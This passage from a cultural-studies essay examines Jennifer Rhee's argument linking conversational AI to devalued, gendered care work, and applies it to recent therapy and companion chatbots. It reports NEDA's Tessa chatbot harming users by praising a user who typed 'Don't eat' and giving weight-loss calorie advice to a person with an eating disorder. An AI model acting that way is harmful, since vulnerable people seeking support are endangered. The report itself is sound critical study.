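Her observation is still a problem for Rhee's argument. Psychiatry was a respected and mostly male profession, so a DOCTOR with a voice might have sounded more like Watson than Siri. But DOCTOR imitated patient listening, which people also expect from wives, mothers and secretaries without paying extra for it. ELIZA combined a doctor's authority with a kind of attention that earns little credit elsewhere. Dillon sees an old division of labor in the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, between a man who creates and a woman who assists.

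### Did machines lower the standing of care work?

Rhee's historical argument is that conversational AI and care have been linked since the 1960s, and DOCTOR, Colby's program and the assistants support this. The book also makes a stronger claim, quoted by both Horgan and *Exploring the Human(ities)*, that the robotic imaginary has "always had at its constitutive center gendered devaluation and racial dehumanization." "Always" is hard to defend, because ELIZA also ran a mathematics tutor and many early AI researchers worked on chess and logical proofs.

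*Exploring the Human(ities)* calls Rhee's account of the field a "(necessary) simplification" and finds it slightly ironic in a book that opposes narrow conceptions. The simplification matters most when Rhee moves from ELIZA to Siri and Alexa. ELIZA looked up keywords in a short list, whereas the assistants relied on statistical models trained on large amounts of recorded speech. They belong in one history because of the role people gave them, not because of their methods.

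Rhee's interpretation of the fictions needs a different kind of support, which close reading can provide. Helen and Samantha offer care without having bodies, and the men who receive it find this convenient. Readers may disagree about how far Powers and Jonze treat this fantasy critically, but it is plainly present in both works.

A reading of one program, one novel and one film can't show that humanlike machines, or stories about them, have lowered the standing of care workers. *Exploring the Human(ities)* notes that Rhee chose her examples deliberately and does not present them as a survey. To test the causal claim, someone would have to compare the pay or status of care workers where such machines spread and where they did not.

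The limited evidence suggests that the low standing came first. At the 2024 event at the Wexner Center for the Arts, the artist Katherine Behar showed photographs from the 1940s, when "computer" was a job title. Most of these computers were women, partly because the war had left more women available for work and employers thought them suited to tedious tasks. Machines then took over both the work and the name. Horgan describes a similar order in the book's chapter on housework, where Rhee asks whose labor people already consider "mindless or 'robotic'."

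Machines may still keep the value of care low, even if they didn't lower it in the first place. People who think care is simple will expect a machine to be able to provide it, and once a machine produces something that passes for care, they have less reason to pay a person well. This weaker causal claim is plausible, though the book's examples don't establish it either.

### The Helpless Robot

Rhee ends each chapter with works of art that present people and robots differently, such as *The Helpless Robot* (1985) by the Canadian artist Norman White. The robot can't move by itself, so it asks passers-by in a synthetic voice to turn it, then criticizes how they do it. Horgan quotes Rhee's description of the result as "alternate circuits of affect," meaning that feelings flow in an unusual direction. In ELIZA and *Her*, a machine that needs nothing gives attention to a person in need, whereas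 White's robot needs visitors to do the work and doesn't thank them.

Behar's exhibition, which Rhee discussed with her in 2024, included a similar work, a hand-sanitizer dispenser that talks back when a visitor holds out a hand. Visitors can rate it at a customer feedback kiosk, which changes its mood unpredictably, so they can't tell whether it is being nice or only pretending. Rhee found it exasperated and "a little snarky." Both works make people notice a kind of service they normally take for granted. But gallery visitors can leave, so neither work can put them in the position of a care worker, who has to come back the next day.

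In the book's epilogue, "The Human: That Which We Have Yet to Know," Rhee proposes treating the human as "an unimaginably capacious category that refuses dehumanizing exclusions." Horgan traces the idea to the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant, who defended people's right to remain opaque to others, and to the philosopher Judith Butler's work on shared vulnerability. On this view, people are vulnerable, depend on one another and can't be fully known, and they don't have to be recognizable, productive or self-sufficient to count as human.

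Treating the human as a category that excludes no one answers the Turing test well, because no judge then has the authority to rule on someone's humanity from a few lines of text. It is less useful for deciding what to do about Samantha, because it gives no obvious reason to exclude a machine. Rhee's thesis requires some way to tell a caregiver from a product that imitates one. Vulnerability might provide it, since a nurse, unlike DOCTOR, can be hurt or worn out.

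The cultural theorist Amelia DeFalco would draw the line between human and machine elsewhere. In *Towards a Theory of Posthuman Care*, she uses the robots of the Swedish television series *Real Humans* to question the assumption that good care has to be human care. She keeps the ideas of embodiment and obligation but doesn't require the caregiver to be a person. Her position is easier to accept for fictional robots than for real ones, because a scriptwriter can give fictional robots obligations.

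### Alexa, radical care and refusal

Rhee returned to the subject in "From ELIZA to Alexa: Automated Care Labour and the Otherwise of Radical Care," a chapter in the 2023 collection *Feminist AI*. Johnson's (2025) review of the collection, also titled *Feminist AI*, describes the chapter's topic as digital assistants, reproductive labor and care. Reproductive labor is the work that keeps people alive and able to go to their jobs, such as cooking, cleaning and raising children. The term covers much more than therapy, including the reminders, shopping lists and timers that people managed as part of running a household before Alexa.

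Amazon has also marketed Alexa for care in the ordinary sense. Its paid Alexa Together subscription let people use an Echo speaker to support elderly or disabled relatives from a distance, and gave them new ways to monitor those relatives. Family members still did the care work.

"Radical care," the alternative in Rhee's title, is a term other feminist writers also use. In *Radical Care*, Gawel (2023) discusses mutual-aid networks, in which people meet each other's needs directly; calls for universal care during the pandemic; and the care that Black Lives Matter organizers built into their movement. In that sense, the alternative to automated care is for people to organize care among themselves, not to make Alexa kinder or less feminine. But volunteers supply much of the labor in mutual aid, so if the complaint is that society expects care for free, mutual aid meets the need for care without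 addressing the complaint.

Rhee gave the broadest version of the argument about labor at the Wexner Center for the Arts. She warned against treating AI as completely new, and said that the ways it displaces and devalues workers and concentrates power in a few companies repeat older relations between automation and labor. Behar's women computers are a good example. Rhee overstates the case when she includes how the systems work among the things that repeat, because no earlier machine could hold the kind of conversation that an ordinary chatbot held in 2024.

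She also said that hidden human workers sustain AI and are central to it, although they seem peripheral. They include the people who label the data that systems learn from. A discussion of baskets at the same event helps explain why such workers go unnoticed. Behar said that robots can't yet weave a basket, so people make every one by hand. The art historian Kris Paulsen observed that baskets are so cheap that shoppers assume a machine made them. The price is low because the people who make them earn low wages.

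Rhee was still more hopeful than Behar, who thought a few very powerful companies were making the decisions about AI. Rhee said her hope came from research on local cases where communities and organizations had successfully pushed back despite what companies told them, though she did not name any at the time. Such refusal also works best against systems that a town or employer installs for everyone, whereas companion chatbots reach people individually, on their own phones, and usually at their request.

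## Therapy and companion chatbots since 2023: how the argument fares

Many people now talk to chatbots about personal matters. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. A survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, and that a third of this group consider the bot a friend.

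Rhee's argument about care labor therefore applies to far more people than when she published her book in 2018. She did not write about the cases below, so the judgments about how well her argument fits them are not hers.

### A helpline and its chatbot

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, ran a helpline for more than 20 years. About half a dozen paid staff trained and supervised up to 165 volunteers, many of whom had recovered from eating disorders. WAER's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023) describes how the pandemic overwhelmed the helpline. Contacts more than doubled, and many came from people who were suicidal or suffering abuse. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46 percent of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply. The staff were burning out and voted to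 form a union.

The helpline staff gave NEDA formal notice of their union vote on March 27, 2023. Four days later the board chair told them on a call that their jobs would end in June, "with a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology." Abbie Harper, a helpline worker and union member, called this "union busting, plain and simple" (Fortune, 2023). NEDA denied any connection. Its managers said that new duties to report self-harm and child abuse had raised its legal risk and insurance premiums, and that volunteers had no crisis training. Four days is very little time to plan the end of a 20-year-old service, so the plan probably existed before the formal notice, though not necessarily before the staff began to organize.

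Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the team that built Tessa with NEDA's money. It was meant for the roughly 80 percent of people with eating disorders who never get formal help, not to do the helpline's job. Tessa took users through a several-week course on body image, choosing only from replies that people had written in advance. In a small study, college students who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than a control group did. Another study by the same team found that Tessa could miss obvious danger. When it asked for a small healthy eating goal and one user typed "Don't eat," it told the user to take a moment to feel proud.

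In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell made the exchange public and sent NEDA the screenshots. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after she sent them.

Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) traces the problem to a feature that let Tessa compose new answers. Cass, the company operating Tessa, had added it the year before. Cass's chief executive said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said nobody had told the association about it. An earlier complaint was that Tessa had urged a user to choose fruit over "unhealthy" snacks. Cass said the line came from the prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not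 written it. Weizenbaum had worried in 1972 that a patient would have no one to argue with. Tessa's users could argue with Cass, NEDA or Fitzsimmons-Craft's team, but the three disagreed about who was responsible.

After the withdrawal, NEDA's chief executive said that closing the helpline and promoting Tessa had been separate decisions, and that NEDA had not meant to suggest that Tessa offered the same human connection. That is hard to reconcile with what the board chair said on the call. If it is true, NEDA stopped providing someone to listen and offered no replacement. Rhee's argument fits either version, because the work already had low status before Tessa. Most of the people doing it were unpaid, and a manager gave "Our volunteers are volunteers" as the reason they were unsuitable.

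Hannah Zeavin, a historian of teletherapy, questioned that dismissal when she spoke to Bender and Hanna in *Beware The Robo-Therapist* (2023). She had trained for four months before she could answer calls on a rape crisis line, though she didn't know what training NEDA gave. The delays were still a failure, and paying staff more would not have removed the legal risk. One volunteer asked why NEDA couldn't keep both, with a chatbot to direct people in crisis to the right service and humans to talk to everyone else, and NEDA's public explanation doesn't rule that out.

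Zeavin also said that nearly all therapy bots are feminized. Bender, a linguist, noticed that Fitzsimmons-Craft called Tessa "her" when describing the attempt to make it empathetic and "it" when conceding that it wasn't human. This is the kind of detail Rhee looks for, though the pattern has exceptions, such as Navi, the male Replika character that helped Julie in Tennessee.

### The people who write the bot

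The anthropologist Valerie Black saw how a mental health chatbot depends on people when she did fieldwork, from 2018 to early 2020, at a Silicon Valley company that sold one, mostly to employers as a staff benefit. In *De-humanizing Care* (Black 2023), she calls the company The Startup. Nobody she met there thought the chatbot was better than a human therapist. Its advantage was that it could talk to thousands of people at once, at any hour, and the company hoped to reach a billion.

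A team with backgrounds in mental health care wrote the chatbot's lines and checked some of its conversations. Most were in their twenties and had burned out in earlier jobs, where they had restrained patients or witnessed gunfire on home visits while struggling to pay rent. They wanted the chatbot to take over direct contact with patients so they could keep doing care work in some form. Black describes them as seeking "displacement." They had good reasons to step back, which complicates the idea that machines simply push caregivers out.

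The team watched a prospective client try a demo of the chatbot. It asked her to think of an important relationship, and she chose her mother. When it asked what emotions the relationship brought up, she replied that she was not in a relationship with her mother. The chatbot repeated its question and seemed about to restart, so Jenna, the psychologist who led the team, paused it, typed an apology for getting confused, and pasted in the rest of its lines by hand. The client never learned that a person had taken over, and Black joked that the team had succeeded in failing the Turing test.

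A person had passed for a machine, a kind of misidentification Rhee wrote about in 2010, but here it served a sales pitch and hid Jenna's work. Black found no sign that staff secretly stood in for the chatbot with ordinary users, and there were far too many conversations for them to have done so.

Diagnosis also officially remained a human task. The chatbot told new users that it could not diagnose them, but an algorithm matched people who reported symptoms of depression to a program for depression. Staff tested new lessons by going through them as users would. They also did much of the work of holding the office together, which Black noticed often fell to Jenna.

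Their pay stayed low in technology. Sofía, a psychologist, had started at the company unpaid to qualify for a work visa, and she told a younger colleague that mental health pays badly "even in tech." The colleague, an intern named Nisha, had earlier taken a job screening violent images for Facebook, partly to make herself easier to rehire. After months of asking for a raise, she got an extra $1.50 an hour, then left for a better offer. Jenna left within a year. She had told the head of engineering that women on her team felt intimidated by him, and he screamed at her, but the founder kept him on.

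Black concludes that these women's biggest problem was how their employer treated them, not the AI. The company treated them as both essential and replaceable, as employers had long treated care workers. This strongly supports the view that care work already had low status, and that machines inherit that status when they do the work. But the evidence comes from one company, where Black counted only three departures in about two years. The division of labor she saw may also not last, since a large language model doesn't need people to write its replies.

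### What a benefit to users proves

Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, ran on such a model. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested it with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, and the differences remained at eight weeks.

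Staff monitored the conversations and intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for example when it gave medical advice. The trial therefore tested the chatbot only under clinicians' supervision, which a company might not provide if it sold the chatbot.

A waiting list fairly represents what happens to people who can't get a therapist, the group Colby had in mind in 1966, but comparing Therabot with one can't show whether it is as good as a therapist. Bender and Hanna objected to the research on Tessa for a similar reason. NEDA's callers had been choosing between a chatbot and a volunteer, and a study that uses a waiting list doesn't compare those two options.

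Results for companionship are less encouraging. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study in *Psychological Science* that followed more than 2,000 people for 12 months and found that chatbots did not make them less lonely. In the Gallup survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the survey can't show whether loneliness led them to AI or AI made them lonelier. These findings don't contradict the Therabot trial, which measured different problems over a much shorter time.

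Therabot's benefit to users does not answer the complaint about workers, but it does make that complaint harder to act on. If Therabot had done nothing, people defending care workers could have opposed it for the patients' sake as well. Since it helped, anyone who wants only humans to provide therapy has to explain to a depressed person on a waiting list why they should wait for a human therapist.

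The trial also supports an argument for Rhee's side. If a few hours of attentive conversation can reduce depression this much, such conversation is very valuable, and so is the skill of people who do it well. But wages depend on how hard workers are to replace as well as on how much good their work does, so Therabot could lower caregivers' pay even if it shows that care is valuable.

### Two laws

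Illinois reserved the work of therapy for people in its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025. The act forbids using AI to make therapeutic decisions independently, to communicate with clients as a therapist would, or to detect their emotions or mental states. Licensed professionals may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Each violation can carry a fine of up to $10,000. The ban on detecting emotions would please Rhee, who criticized systems that assume everyone shows feelings in the same way.

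But the Illinois law protects a profession, and most of the people Rhee worries about don't belong to one. It exempts peer support, so it doesn't protect volunteers like NEDA's from being replaced, and it doesn't cover home aides or nannies. It also exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, which gives companies a reason to avoid calling their products therapy. Black watched the industry switch from "mental health" to "wellness" and "life coach" around 2018, then back in 2020. *Beyond humanism* points out that a companion chatbot is much easier to launch than one that openly treats an illness, because the companion needs no regulatory approval.

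California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers companion chatbots. If a chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is AI. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and anyone injured by a violation can sue.

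Rhee once hoped that mistaking the machine for a person would be productive, but the disclosure rule treats that mistake as a harm. The rule protects people who are fooled. Julie always knew what Navi was, and Weizenbaum's secretary knew what DOCTOR was, so a reminder would have told them nothing new. The rules on suicide are more useful here, since they apply whether or not the user is mistaken about the machine.

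Neither law covers pay or how an employer introduces a chatbot. NEDA's staff would have gained more from a right to negotiate before Tessa replaced them.

### Should a machine do this work?

In *The Last Human Job* (2024), the sociologist Allison Pugh describes the "connective labor" of therapists, teachers, chaplains and others, who come to understand another person and let that person feel seen. She thinks something is missing even when a chatbot helps, because no human relationship exists when one side is a machine. Weizenbaum made a similar objection in 1976, but Pugh bases hers on a study of the people who do this work.

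Rhee would agree that this work takes skill and that employers overlook it. She is warier than Pugh of defending it as distinctively human, because people have used that standard to exclude other people. Pugh can reply that the line she draws excludes no one, since every patient and caregiver is on the same side of it. Pugh's position is a weaker answer to Julie, who felt better even though she knew that no human was there.

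The feminist theorist Helen Hester, who traced digital assistants back to the secretary, is more open to automation. In *The Automated Heart*, Hester (2024) asks which work machines should save people from. Her example is Jibo, a small household robot that went on sale in 2017 for about $900. In its advertisement, Jibo reads a child a story and takes photographs at a party, while women still bake, shop and cook the holiday dinner. When the company announced it would shut down Jibo's servers, some owners grieved. Hester concludes that technology companies have "automated quality time" and left the drudgery to people.

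Hester would reverse this by having machines do more of the lifting and paperwork so that caregivers have time to talk. In a 2013 survey, 86 percent of nurses had left some care undone on their last shift for lack of time, most often comforting or talking with patients. Hester's model is Buurtzorg, a Dutch organization in which small teams of nurses manage themselves and use software to keep records while they visit people at home.

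Hester and Rhee both object to technology that presents old gender roles as the future. Hester expects more from machines, whereas the radical care in Rhee's chapter relies on people organizing care among themselves. NEDA is a good example of Hester's complaint, since it automated the talking. But the staff at Black's company complicate her argument, because talking to distressed patients was part of what had worn them out. Conversation is quality time for a parent with a free evening, but it may feel very different to a counselor at the end of a shift.

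Some feminist scholars of technology defend the chatbots' users. *Beyond humanism* calls Weizenbaum's insistence on keeping people and machines apart "reactionary humanism." The article draws on Donna Haraway, who argues that humans become who they are through relationships with other beings, including animals and machines. Julie had tried counseling and disliked it. With her chatbot, Navi, to report back to, she started doing small things again, such as mowing the lawn. The article admits that other users risk addiction, isolation and abuse.

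Many people also find a machine easier to confide in than a professional. Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* reports that 51 percent of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 said it was easy to discuss mental health and personal issues with a chatbot, compared with 37 percent for a psychologist and 68 percent for friends. Zeavin explains that the first suicide hotlines, in the 1950s, offered anonymity partly because attempted suicide was a crime in Britain and much of the United States. A chatbot seems even safer because no person is listening, but the company may keep the conversation and use it to train other systems.

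Rhee's 2010 essay is close to this defense, since it also valued closeness with machines and doubted that "human" was a fixed category. In her later work, she asks about the people who would otherwise do the caring, whom *Beyond humanism* leaves out. The article mentions only in a footnote that Replika charges extra for voice conversations.

Black disagrees with Rhee more directly. Rhee worries that theorists who want to move beyond the human forget people who have never been fully counted as human. Black, following the disability scholar Eunjung Kim, starts with people the care system has already failed, and argues that receiving care from a machine need not make them less human. This argument is persuasive where the alternative is no care at all, but it is harder to apply where an organization can create that situation itself, as NEDA did when it closed a helpline that nearly 70,000 people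 had used in a year.
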